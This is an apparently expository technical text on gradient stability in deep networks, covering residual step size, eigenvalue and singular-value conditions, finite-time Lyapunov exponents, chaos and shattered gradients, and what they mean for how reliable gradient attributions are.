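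These designs give up little accuracy. On the MNIST digits, Haber and Ruthotto's 16-layer networks had validation errors of 1.53% (ordinary), 1.38% (antisymmetric) and 1.58% (Hamiltonian). On a task with two interleaved spirals, the ordinary and Hamiltonian networks both reached the best possible accuracy, but the ordinary network needed 1,024 layers and the Hamiltonian one needed 32. Chang and colleagues obtained 94.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 218-layer Hamiltonian network, compared with 94.26% for an ordinary 110-layer residual network with a similar number of parameters. At 1,202 layers, the Hamiltonian network reached 93.84% and the ordinary one 92.07%, although the Hamiltonian network had half as many parameters. It was also up to 13 percentage points more accurate when they trained on 3% or 4% of the images.

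*Stable Tensor Neural Networks for Rapid Deep Learning* (Newman, Horesh and colleagues, 2018) reports a small experiment with 32-layer networks trained to separate points in nested spheres. Euler networks with $h = 0.5$ and $h = 0.25$ tore the data apart or squashed it, whereas a Hamiltonian network with $h = 1$ left the classes easy to separate. The Hamiltonian network also used a different equation and solver, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of step size.

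Accuracy is at best indirect evidence about attributions. In *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*, Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021) directly measured the backward product $M$, the product of Jacobians from some layer to the output. For their version of the Hamiltonian network, $M^\top Q M = Q$ for a fixed antisymmetric matrix $Q$. Taking norms gives $\|Q\| \le \|M\|^2 \|Q\|$, so $\|M\| \ge 1$ at any depth and for any weights. In a 32-layer network trained on a two-class toy problem, the norm stayed between 1 and 11 throughout training. In an ordinary 32-layer network without residual connections, the norms fell almost to zero in most layers and accuracy never rose above chance.

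The lower bound applies only to the most sensitive direction, so the gradient of a particular output can still be small if that output depends little on that direction.

### Scaling the residual branch

In a trained network, $h$ and $f$ appear only as a product. A residual branch with $h = 1$ is the same as a branch ten times as large with $h = 0.1$, so the stability condition applies to the eigenvalues of the whole branch's Jacobian, with $h$ already included. Multiplying every branch by a constant between 0 and 1 is equivalent to shortening the step, and moves these eigenvalues toward zero and each layer's factor toward 1.

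Reducing the step size $h$ also shortens the total time $hL$ if the number of layers $L$ stays the same. With $a = 3$, ten layers amplify the signal about a million times at $h = 1$ and only 14 times at $h = 0.1$. Most of this improvement comes from following a growing solution for a tenth as long. Solving the original equation more accurately over the original total time would require ten times as many layers.

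Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, tested such a factor in GPT-2 language models. They multiplied the output of every attention and feed-forward sublayer by $\Delta t$, which plays the part of $h$. They also compared two placements of layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Pre-LN, the common choice, normalizes the input to each sublayer, and Peri-LN normalizes both input and output. Their analysis shows that under Pre-LN a sublayer's Jacobian grows in proportion to its activations, whereas under Peri-LN it does not. The validation losses (lower is better) were:

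| Parameters | Pre-LN, $\Delta t = 1$ | Pre-LN, $\Delta t = 0.1$ | Peri-LN, $\Delta t = 1$ | Peri-LN, $\Delta t = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 5.43 | 3.13 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| 774 million | 2.90 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.89 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.89 | 2.87 |

With the shorter step, the one model that had trained badly trained well, and the others barely changed. In a separate test with the smallest model, Pre-LN training diverged in one run out of five with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and in three out of five without it. Peri-LN never diverged. In the largest model, the hidden states also grew more slowly with depth when $\Delta t$ was 0.1. Kan and colleagues' theory predicts a more stable gradient, and their losses are compatible with that prediction, but they do not report the size of the backward product in the trained models, which would test it directly.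 Larger weights could also have offset part of the effect of the shorter step, as with ResNet-101.

A network can also learn its own scale. In *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, Jemley (2026) replaced two middle layers of a small transformer with a neural ODE and scaled its output by a trainable factor. The factor fell from 0.1 to 0.065 in 500 training steps, which Jemley interprets as a preference for small, stable updates. However, the ordinary transformer in the same experiment took full-sized steps and had no exploding gradients either, so the small scale may have been unnecessary for stability.

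For a network that nobody designed with a step size in mind, *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) defines one that can be measured: the size of a branch's output divided by the size of the residual stream it joins. If this ratio is $\alpha$ and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, the size $s$ of the stream changes according to

$$s_{l+1}^2 = s_l^2\,(1 + \alpha^2 + 2\alpha c).$$

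At $\alpha = 0.1$, an update in the same direction as the stream enlarges it by 10%, while a perpendicular update enlarges it by only 0.5%. To keep the stream bounded in a network with $L$ layers, $\alpha$ has to shrink like $1/L$ if the updates keep pointing along the stream, and like $1/\sqrt{L}$ if they are perpendicular to it. The same two scalings apply to smooth and independent weights, respectively.

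The ratio takes little computation, but it measures the size of the update. The backward signal depends on the update's derivative, and a branch can add very little to the stream and still have a large Jacobian.

### When eigenvalues mislead

Eigenvalues work well when the same map is applied repeatedly. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) studies networks that predict a physical system one time step ahead and use that prediction as the next input. Models that added a small correction, with a time step of 0.001, had eigenvalues close to 1, and their errors accumulated slowly. Models that predicted the next state directly had much larger eigenvalues and diverged quickly.

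In most deep networks every layer has its own weights. Consider a layer whose full Jacobian, including the identity, is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the layer passes the test comfortably, and so does a layer with Jacobian $A^\top$. Placed one after the other, they multiply the signal by

$$A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 5 \\ 5 & 100.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

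which has an eigenvalue of about 100.5. This matrix equals its own transpose, so the backward signal can grow by the same factor. Ten layers that alternate between the two can amplify a gradient ten billion times, although every eigenvalue of every layer is 0.5.

Haber and Ruthotto's requirement that the weights change slowly rules out this alternation, but not a milder version of the problem. Even a single $A$ turns the vector $(0, 1)$ into $(10, 0.5)$. Two copies still amplify it about tenfold, and the signal falls below its original size only after several more, reaching about a fifth of that size after ten. The eigenvalues correctly predict the behavior of a long stack of identical layers, but a real network may end while the signal is still amplified.

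The backward signal grows because $A$ is not normal. A normal matrix commutes with its transpose. Its eigenvectors can be chosen perpendicular, so its largest stretch equals its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. In general, the largest stretch is the largest singular value, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$, and it is about 10 for $A$. A shorter step would not remove the growth, because even the exact solution of the differential equation with $J_f = A - I$ amplifies some changes about sevenfold before they decay.

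Imaginary eigenvalues offer no guarantee either, even when the weights are the same in every layer. Galimberti and colleagues show this with the equation

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \epsilon \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \tanh(y).$$

Every point travels around a closed orbit, but different orbits take different times to complete. Neighbouring points on different orbits therefore drift out of step, and the gradient grows without limit as the network gets deeper, however small $\epsilon$ is. In this example the growth is roughly proportional to depth, far slower than exponential. A corrected notion, the kinematic eigenvalue, does determine stability when layers differ, but Galimberti and colleagues point out that computing it is as hard as solving for the backward product itself.

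A condition on singular values avoids these failures. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives one for residual networks. Suppose that for every vector $v$ of length 1 the branch's Jacobian $G$ satisfies $v^\top G v \le -m$, with $m > 0$, and that $G$ stretches no vector by more than $M$. Then

$$\|(I + hG)v\|^2 = 1 + 2h\,v^\top G v + h^2\|Gv\|^2 \le 1 - 2hm + h^2M^2 .$$

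The right-hand side is below 1 if $h < 2m/M^2$. Every layer then shrinks every small change, so no product of such layers can amplify one, however much the layers differ. For the scalar example with $a = -3$, both $m$ and $M$ are 3 and the limit is again $2/3$. For $A - I$ no positive $m$ exists, so the condition correctly fails.

Few useful networks would meet the condition that every layer's largest singular value is at most 1. A classifier has to amplify some of the small differences between images that look alike but belong to different classes, and a network that shrinks every difference at every layer gradually loses information about its input. Multiplying the layers' largest singular values bounds the gradient even when some exceed 1, but the bound can be far too large. If one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the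 reverse, the bound is 100 although the two layers together change nothing.

For a trained network, it is usually simpler to examine the product directly. Backpropagation already computes the gradient at every layer, so one backward pass shows where it grows for a given input and output. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures the worst-case growth rate at that input. The eigenvalue and singular-value conditions are more useful to someone designing an architecture, who has no trained weights to measure yet.

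### Large gradients and unsteady gradients

All these conditions concern the size of the gradient. For many attributions the size hardly matters, because software usually rescales a heat map before displaying it, and a gradient 1,024 times as large gives exactly the same picture. What would spoil the picture is a gradient that changes direction between similar inputs, and a stable layer can have that fault. Take a residual layer with $h = 1$ and

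$$f(x) = -x + 0.0009 \sin(1000x).$$

A layer with output $0.0009 \sin(1000x)$ has derivative $0.9\cos(1000x)$. This derivative is the factor by which the layer multiplies the backward signal, and it lies between $-0.9$ and $0.9$ at every input, so the layer passes both the eigenvalue test and the singular-value test. Yet the attribution can change from $0.9$ to $-0.9$ when $x$ moves by about 0.003. The stability condition does not measure gradient correlation, so it cannot be used to determine whether a shorter residual step also makes gradients at nearby inputs more alike.

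## Lyapunov exponents and chaotic sensitivity

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the largest singular value of the Jacobian product $J = J_L \cdots J_1$, divided by the number of layers $L$. The network therefore multiplies the size of a small change to a given input by at most $\sigma_{\max}(J) = e^{\lambda L}$. If $\lambda$ is positive, at least one small change grows, and if it is negative, all of them shrink. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the largest possible growth is 3.3-fold over 12 layers and about 22,000-fold over 100.

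The exponent also limits the size of the gradient. Suppose the score is $F = c^\top x_L$, where $x_L$ holds the final activations and $c$ is a fixed set of weights. A singular value decomposition splits $J$ into perpendicular input directions $v_i$, each of which $J$ stretches by a factor $\sigma_i$ and turns into an output direction $u_i$. The gradient is then

$$\nabla F = J^\top c = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(u_i^\top c)\, v_i ,$$

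and its length is at most $\sigma_{\max}\|c\|$. If $\sigma_1$ is far larger than the others, the gradient points almost exactly along $v_1$, unless $c$ is nearly perpendicular to $u_1$. The heat maps for different classes would then look alike apart from their sign and overall strength.

If $J$ includes the last step to a single score, it has one row, and its largest singular value is the length of the gradient. In the small network worked by hand earlier, the gradient is $(3, -1)$ on one side of a switch and $(1, 1)$ on the other. The corresponding exponents, 0.58 and 0.17, reflect the drop in the gradient's length but not the change in sign of the second feature's attribution.

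### Computing the exponent

For a language model, $J$ is usually too large to write down. With 1,000 tokens and 1,536 numbers per token, it has more than two trillion entries. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, avoid this for attention sublayers with power iteration, which needs only products of $J$ with single vectors. For a whole network the steps are:

1. Choose a random input direction $v$ of length 1.
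2. Compute $u = Jv$ by carrying the direction forward through the layers. The length of $u$ is the current estimate of $\sigma_{\max}$.
3. Compute $w = J^\top u$ by ordinary backpropagation.
4. Replace $v$ with $w/\|w\|$ and return to step 2. When the estimate stops changing, take its logarithm and divide by $L$.

Each round multiplies $v$ by $J^\top J$, which enlarges its component along the most stretched direction more than any other. Jaca and colleagues use 50 rounds. For the matrix $A$ from the discussion of eigenvalues, whose rows are $(0.5, 10)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, starting at $v = (1, 0)$ gives a first estimate of 0.5 for $\sigma_{\max}$. The second estimate is 10.02, which is correct to two decimals. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close together. Stopping early can only underestimate the exponent, since no direction grows by more than $\sigma_{\max}$.

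### Why a short network cannot be chaotic

The ordinary Lyapunov exponent is the limit of $\lambda$ as the number of steps goes to infinity. In many systems almost every starting point gives the same limit, so the exponent describes the system as a whole. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) defines a path as chaotic if it has a positive exponent and does not settle into a cycle. Definitions usually also require the path to stay within a bounded region. This excludes the rule $x \to 2x$, which has a positive exponent but sends every nonzero point off to infinity.

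A trained network has no such limit, because it has no further layers. Language models have between 6 and about 100 layers, as Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out. One could imagine extra layers, but different extensions would give different limits. (Random networks do have an ordered and a chaotic phase in theory, but the theory takes their depth to infinity.)

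Even the sign of a finite-time exponent can depend on the network's depth. For a stack of identical layers with Jacobian $A$, the exponent is positive for up to seven layers, negative from eight layers on, and approaches $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$ as depth goes to infinity. The finite-time exponent also varies from input to input, which is an advantage here because an attribution concerns one input and one network of fixed depth.

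Text generation can run for thousands of steps, since the model appends each new token to its own input. Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in this process, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that always chose its most likely next token. They slightly altered the numerical representation of a prompt and compared the resulting texts. In about 90% of pairs, the texts were identical at first, then differed in one token and quickly separated. The distance between them grew in jumps, so an exponential curve generally fitted it poorly. An attribution for a single next-token score would not capture this sensitivity, because it covers only one pass through the layers and choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful derivative.

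### Derivatives of chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, a derivative can be exactly right and still be nearly useless. The rule

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t)$$

keeps any starting value between 0 and 1 within that range, and its exponent is $\log 2$ for almost every start. The derivative of $x_t$ with respect to $x_0$ therefore roughly doubles at each step. After ten steps, for starting values near 0.5, it swings between about $-1{,}024$ and $1{,}024$, changing sign whenever $x_0$ moves by about 0.0015. But the average of $x_t$ over a small range of starting values approaches $1/2$ wherever that range lies. After many steps, shifting the whole range has almost no effect on the average outcome.

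*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the same contrast in larger programs. In one experiment, a small neural network controlled a simulated robot. The loss changed smoothly with the network's weights over a few simulation steps, but became jagged over more steps. Averaging over the controller's random choices made the loss smooth again, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps. Each gradient contains the Jacobian product of a single run, so estimating the average gradient can take exponentially many runs.

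The growth did not occur in every case. Metz and colleagues also differentiated through the training of a small network by a learned optimizer. Many randomly chosen directions in the optimizer's weights gave a flat, well-behaved loss, and they selected one direction out of ten to show the instability. In a third experiment, which packed disks into a box, the derivatives were poorly behaved when the disks started in random positions. Earlier work had obtained usable derivatives by starting near a stable packing.

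They also discuss a way to estimate the slope of the smoothed loss without differentiating through the simulation. One runs the program with randomly shifted parameters and compares the outputs. Their illustration is a shallow bowl with a fast wave on it, such as

$$\ell(x) = \left(\tfrac{x}{10}\right)^2 + 0.1\sin(10x) + 0.1 .$$

The slope of the wave swings between $-1$ and $1$, while the bowl's slope is only $x/50$. Averaging over random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.3 reduces the wave's slope to about 0.01 and leaves the bowl's slope unchanged. As the wave gets faster, estimates based on derivatives become more variable, but those based on outputs do not. However, the output-based method becomes inefficient with many parameters, and an image can have hundreds of thousands of pixels.

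Mikhaeil and colleagues proved how the gradient in recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at every time step, depends on the network's long-run behavior. If the network approaches a stable fixed point or cycle, the Jacobian between distant steps shrinks exponentially, and the gradient of the loss stays bounded. If it approaches a chaotic attractor, the Jacobian grows exponentially, and the gradient diverges for almost every starting point. If it settles into a combination of rhythms that never exactly repeats, the Jacobian may grow or shrink, but more slowly than any exponential. These results also cover LSTMs and GRUs, whose designers added gates to keep gradients under control.

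Čukarska, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Random-Feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems*, extended the divergence result to neural ODEs. When such a model learns from chaotic data, the gradient of its loss grows at least exponentially with the length of the training sequence. A better solver does not help, because the growth is a property of the equation itself. They also derived bounds from the finite-time exponent. Practitioners can compute these bounds at the sequence length they are using, so the bounds give a practical warning of exploding gradients.

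### Forcing and shadowing

Mikhaeil and colleagues proposed a remedy for training. Every $\tau$ steps they replace the network's internal state with one inferred from the data, which also cuts the Jacobian product at that point. They recommend choosing $\tau$ close to the predictability time

$$\tau_{\text{pred}} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

the time in which a small error doubles. When an LSTM learned the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic model of convection, an interval of 30 steps reproduced the system well, whereas 5 was too short and 200 too long. The best intervals also agreed with the predictability time for temperature records from a German weather station. Gradient clipping, the usual practice of capping the gradient's size, did much worse. For attributions this remedy would be unsuitable, because cutting the product assigns zero influence to everything before the cut.

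Shadowing addresses a different problem, which is to find how the long-run average of a chaotic system changes with a parameter. Suppose a system doubles $x$ at each step, adds a constant $\gamma$ and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If two runs start from the same $x$ but the second uses $\gamma + \epsilon$, the gap between them is $\epsilon$ after one step, then $3\epsilon$, then $7\epsilon$. If the second run instead starts $\epsilon$ lower, the gap remains $-\epsilon$ forever, because $2(-\epsilon) + \epsilon = -\epsilon$. The second run then shadows the first, and comparing the two gives a sensitivity that stays bounded.

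Ni (2022), in *Backpropagation in Hyperbolic Chaos via Adjoint Shadowing*, developed the backward version. Backpropagation through a long run computes a signal

$$\nu_n = J_n^\top \nu_{n+1} + \omega_n ,$$

where $\omega_n$ is the derivative of the averaged quantity at step $n$. If $J_n = 2$ and $\omega_n = 1$ throughout, starting from zero at the end gives 1, 3, 7 and so on, up to 1,023 after ten steps. The constant signal $\nu_n = -1$ satisfies the same equation and never grows.

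Ni proved that exactly one solution stays bounded when the system is uniformly hyperbolic, meaning that its directions divide into some that expand and some that contract, at rates bounded away from zero. To construct this solution, one splits each $\omega_n$ into a contracting part, which fades as backpropagation carries it back in time, and an expanding part, which fades when carried forward. The solution at each step adds the contracting parts from later steps and subtracts the expanding parts from earlier ones. An algorithm based on this idea handled a fluid simulation with a million dimensions, using roughly as much computation as running the simulation.

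Even for chaotic systems, the bounded signal gives only part of the derivative of the long-run average, and the rest must be calculated separately. The signal's part can be a good approximation on its own if few directions expand and some further statistical assumptions hold. The method also requires uniform hyperbolicity, which is a strong condition. Ni notes that weather systems seem to have many directions that violate it.

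An attribution measures how a particular output depends on a particular input after a fixed number of layers. Shadowing moves the starting point and averages over an infinitely long run, and that average usually does not depend on the original starting point. Shadowing therefore cannot repair the gradient of an image classifier or of a single language-model prediction.

### Measurements in language models

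Farid measured exponents in the 6-layer Pythia-70M and the 12-layer Pythia-160M, using eight prompts of 16 tokens. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. For each layer, Farid calculated the logarithm of the largest singular value and subtracted the growth of the residual stream, because a stream that doubled in size would otherwise seem to double every disturbance. Farid did not correct the exponent of the whole network this way. The last row of the table divides the logarithm of the whole network's largest singular value by the sum of the logarithms for the separate layers. This ratio would be 1 if every layer's most stretched direction lined up with the next layer's most sensitive direction.

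| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of a single layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole network | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment between layers | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Training made single layers much more expansive, but their stretching directions became less aligned, so expansion across the whole network increased far less. Multiplying the whole-network exponents by the number of layers gives the logarithm of the total amplification. In both models, a small perturbation in the most sensitive direction grew about 200-fold before training and roughly 1,000-fold afterward.

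By comparison, multiplying the layers' largest singular values gives only an upper bound on amplification, which is in the hundreds of millions for the trained 70M model and the tens of trillions for the trained 160M model.

Both models are very small by current standards, and the contexts were short. The exponent also describes the worst possible change to all 16 tokens' activations together. Replacing one token, or patching one attention head, may change them in a much less sensitive direction.

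Jaca and colleagues examined which parts of a layer cause the stretching. They used the reasoning model from their text-generation experiments and a second model with 3.8 billion parameters. In the feed-forward sublayers, the largest singular value was above 1 at every depth. Even a random disturbance grew on average, except in the first few layers.

Attention responds to a disturbance in two ways. If $X$ holds the token vectors, $P$ the attention weights and $W$ the combined value and output matrices, the output is $PXW$ and its change is

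$$\delta Y = (\delta P)\,XW + P\,(\delta X)\,W .$$

The second term averages the disturbances of different tokens, so apart from the effect of $W$, its size at any token cannot exceed the largest disturbance among the tokens that token attends to. The first term, which arises because the disturbance changes where the model attends, can be much larger. The largest singular value of attention was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

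Normalization works in the opposite direction. For RMSNorm, a common form of layer normalization, the Jacobian is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\|x\|}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the length of the vector $x$ and learned scale factors are left out. The bracket removes any part of the disturbance that points along $x$. The factor in front shrinks the remainder when $x$ is large, so if an earlier layer has doubled both the state and the disturbance, normalization undoes the doubling. The residual connection, meanwhile, carries the original disturbance past all of these operations unchanged.

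Together, these effects made a small disturbance grow quickly in the first few layers, stay about the same size through the middle of the network and shrink in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to the initial disturbance, with a fitted power of $0.993 \pm 0.007$ (exact proportionality would give 1). This means that a first-order calculation predicts the size of the response to finite disturbances of this magnitude. The proportionality broke down below a certain size because rounding in the 16-bit arithmetic set a floor. The test measured only size, so it does not show that the gradient points in a steady direction.

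### Large exponents at decision boundaries

Classifiers offer the clearest evidence of what a large exponent means. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected tanh networks to separate points inside a circle from points outside it, then mapped the exponent across the plane. The largest values formed a ridge along the decision boundary, and in deep networks the most sensitive direction ran straight across the boundary.

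A network that classifies well can hardly avoid such a ridge. If it outputs $-1$ at one point and $+1$ at a point 0.02 away, its slope must reach at least 100 somewhere between them. The amplification on the ridge should therefore depend on how close the two classes are. Consistent with this, Storm and colleagues found that the total amplification leveled off as they added layers, and at a higher value when the training points were denser. The second singular value kept shrinking, so one direction came to dominate the Jacobian.

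The ridge faded as the layers became wider. A wide network can spread its inputs over so many dimensions that the output layer alone can separate the classes, so the hidden layers hardly need to stretch anything. Storm and colleagues confirmed that this is possible by leaving the hidden weights random and training only the output weights. The error fell as the random layers became wider, although it was still lower with full training. A wide network can therefore have a sharp decision boundary even if its exponent map is flat.

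For the MNIST digits, Storm and colleagues used a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each, which reached 98.88% accuracy. Exponents were small or even negative for typical examples of a digit and larger in the areas between digits. Test images with larger exponents were misclassified more often and had higher predictive uncertainty, which they measured from the averaged outputs of ten networks with different initial weights. When they gradually altered a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary and then fell again.

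In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) found similar ridges in two neural ODEs with quite different equations, both trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The ridges did not coincide exactly with the decision boundaries because the exponents did not account for the final linear layer. In another experiment, Kuehn and Wöhrer penalized large exponents during training. The exponents fell almost everywhere, but the predictions hardly changed because the final layer compensated.

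Rescaling has the same effect. Dividing the last hidden activations by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 10 leaves every prediction and input gradient unchanged, but it lowers the exponent by $\log(10)/L$. Comparing exponents between models is therefore risky unless the calculation extends to the score being explained.

Kuehn and Wöhrer's penalty can also change the classifier itself. When they applied it only to the first fifth of the ODE's time interval, part of the ridge disappeared and the band of low-confidence predictions widened, while the classifier remained accurate on the data. The lower exponent in that case reflects a more gradual decision. The gradient became smaller because the model's output actually responded less to small input changes.

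This suggests that a large exponent near a decision boundary often reflects true sensitivity, which the gradient measures correctly. Storm and colleagues studied the error and uncertainty of predictions and did not test attributions, so their results are not evidence that attributions with large exponents are noisy. A model may give similar probabilities to a digit being a 4 or a 9, and its gradient may still correctly identify the pixels that would change the decision.

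Two functions of one variable show why the exponent cannot settle the matter:

$$F_1(x) = \tanh(50x), \qquad F_2(x) = 0.05\sin(1000x).$$

Suppose two functions both have a slope of 50 at $x = 0$, and so the same exponent there. For a move from $-0.01$ to $0.01$, the gradient predicts a rise of 1. The first function has a sharp decision boundary and rises by 0.92, so its gradient is a good guide. The second falls by 0.05, and its slope changes sign about every 0.003 in $x$. Telling such cases apart requires comparing gradients at neighbouring inputs, as gradient correlation does.

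## Shattered gradients

Gradient correlation is easiest to see in a network with one input number and one output, because its gradient can be plotted as a curve. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) plotted such curves for untrained networks with 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between $-2$ and $2$, and measured its autocorrelation, the correlation between gradients at inputs a given distance apart.

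With a single hidden layer, the curve resembled brown noise, the path of a random walk. The derivative is then the sum of the output weights of all the units that are on. Moving to the next grid point switches only a few of the 200 units, so the sum changes little and neighbouring gradients are similar. With 24 layers, the curve resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. An attribution based on such a gradient would no longer hold at the next grid point, only 0.016 away. The curve for a 50-layer residual network kept much more of its structure.

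### Why the correlation halves with each layer

The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over paths. A path picks one unit from each layer, and it contributes the product of the weights along it if all its units are on. In a network with $L$ layers of $N$ units there are $N^L$ paths. Suppose the initial weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $2/N$, the usual choice for ReLU. The products for any two different paths are then uncorrelated, so the variance of the gradient is the number of active paths times the variance of one product. If each input turns on half of the units in every layer, the variance is

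$$\left(\frac{N}{2}\right)^L \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L = 1 .$$

A path contributes to the covariance between the gradients at two inputs only if it is active for both. If each input turns on its half independently of the other, a quarter of the units in each layer are on for both, and the covariance is

$$\left(\frac{N}{4}\right)^L \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L = 2^{-L} .$$

Since the variance is 1, this covariance is also the correlation. It falls to about 0.001 after 10 layers and $10^{-15}$ after 50, while the typical size of the gradient stays the same.

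### Residual connections

In a residual layer, the signal can also bypass the units, whatever the input. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by $1 + 1$ and the covariance by $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}$. The correlation is $(3/4)^L$, which falls more slowly than $2^{-L}$ but still exponentially. The variance also grows to $2^L$. Dividing each layer's output by $\sqrt{2}$ removes this growth but leaves the correlation unchanged.

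Batch normalization changes the result much more. It subtracts each unit's average over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation, so every residual branch starts from activations of the same size. Meanwhile the residual stream keeps growing, and by layer $l$ a branch is only about $1/\sqrt{l}$ as large as the stream it joins. Such a branch adds $1/l$ to the variance factor instead of 1, and half as much to the covariance factor. Over the whole network, these factors multiply to

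$$\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{l}\right) = L, \qquad \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2l}\right) \approx 1.13\sqrt{L},$$

so the correlation falls only like $1/\sqrt{L}$. If one also multiplies each branch by a constant $\beta$, the variance becomes $1 + \beta^2(L-1)$ and the correlation falls like $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$.

For a 100-layer residual network, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 at $\beta = 1$. The first figure does not come from the formula $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, which would give 1. For 50 layers the formula gives 1.4, which is impossible for a correlation. It describes very deep networks and holds only when $\beta\sqrt{L}$ is well above 1. For small $\beta$, a better approximation is $1/\sqrt{1 + \beta^2(L-1)}$. The exact products give these correlations:

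| Network | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| Residual, no normalization | 0.06 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Residual, batch normalization, $\beta = 1$ | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Residual, batch normalization, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Since a smaller $\beta$ amounts to a shorter step, shortening the step does make gradients more alike, at least in random networks. Balduzzi and colleagues also analyzed layers of the form

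$$x_{l+1} = \gamma_1 x_l + \gamma_2 W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_l), \qquad \gamma_1^2 + \gamma_2^2 = 1,$$

where the gradient correlation is $(\gamma_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma_2^2)^L$. With $\gamma_2 = 1/\sqrt{L}$, it approaches $1/\sqrt{e} \approx 0.61$ and does not fall any further with depth. This is the same scaling that gives a useful deep limit when the weights of different layers are independent. The drawback is that each layer changes its input less and less as the network gets deeper. In the extreme case, a network that returned its input unchanged would have perfectly correlated gradients.

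The theorems cover fully connected networks, but untrained convolutional networks behaved similarly. Balduzzi and colleagues built plain and residual versions with 2 to 50 layers, all with batch normalization, and computed gradients for batches of CIFAR-10 images. They measured the effective rank of each batch of gradients, which is low when the gradients for different images share a few main directions. As depth increased, the effective rank approached that of random noise much faster in the plain networks than in the residual ones. The average gradient over a batch also shrank faster, because unrelated gradients largely cancel.

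To test whether shattering makes deep networks hard to train, they designed an initialization that avoids it. Each layer has pairs of ReLU units that receive $x$ and $-x$, and the weights on the second unit of each pair are the negative of those on the first:

$$W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = Wx .$$

The network starts out linear, so its gradient is the same at every input, and it becomes nonlinear as training changes the weights. With this initialization, networks of up to 198 layers trained about as well on CIFAR-10 as residual networks. At 198 layers, an ordinary ReLU network did worse than a linear model, which reached 40% accuracy. But the initialization also used orthogonal weight matrices, which help deep linear networks train, so shattering may not explain the whole difference.

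### Inputs that start close together

The figure of one quarter applies to unrelated inputs. If the gradients for photographs of a cat and a truck have nothing in common, there may be nothing wrong with either. Attributions become untrustworthy when gradients differ between inputs that are nearly the same.

A ReLU unit without a bias is on when its weight vector makes an angle of less than 90° with its input. If the weights point in a random direction, two inputs at an angle $\theta$ both turn the unit on with probability

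$$\frac{\pi - \theta}{2\pi} .$$

This is one half for identical directions and one quarter at 90°. Multiplying by $N$ units and a weight variance of $2/N$ gives a factor per layer of

$$1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi} .$$

*Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) uses the same factor, written in terms of the cosine. The factor is 0.5 at 90°, which matches the halving in the theorem, and 0.9 at 18°. If the inputs stayed 18° apart throughout the network, the correlation between their gradients would be about 0.005 after 50 layers.

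In practice, the angle changes from layer to layer. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, any two activation vectors have a positive part in common. In a wide random network without normalization, inputs at 90° are only 71° apart after one layer. The general rule is

$$\cos\theta_{l+1} = c(\theta_l), \qquad c(\theta) = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi},$$

and the angle keeps shrinking. Subtracting each unit's average removes the common part. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *MimicNorm*, derived the resulting rule for a network that subtracts the mean from its weights, a substitute for batch normalization with a similar effect:

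$$\cos\theta_{l+1} = \frac{c(\theta_l) - 1/\pi}{1 - 1/\pi} .$$

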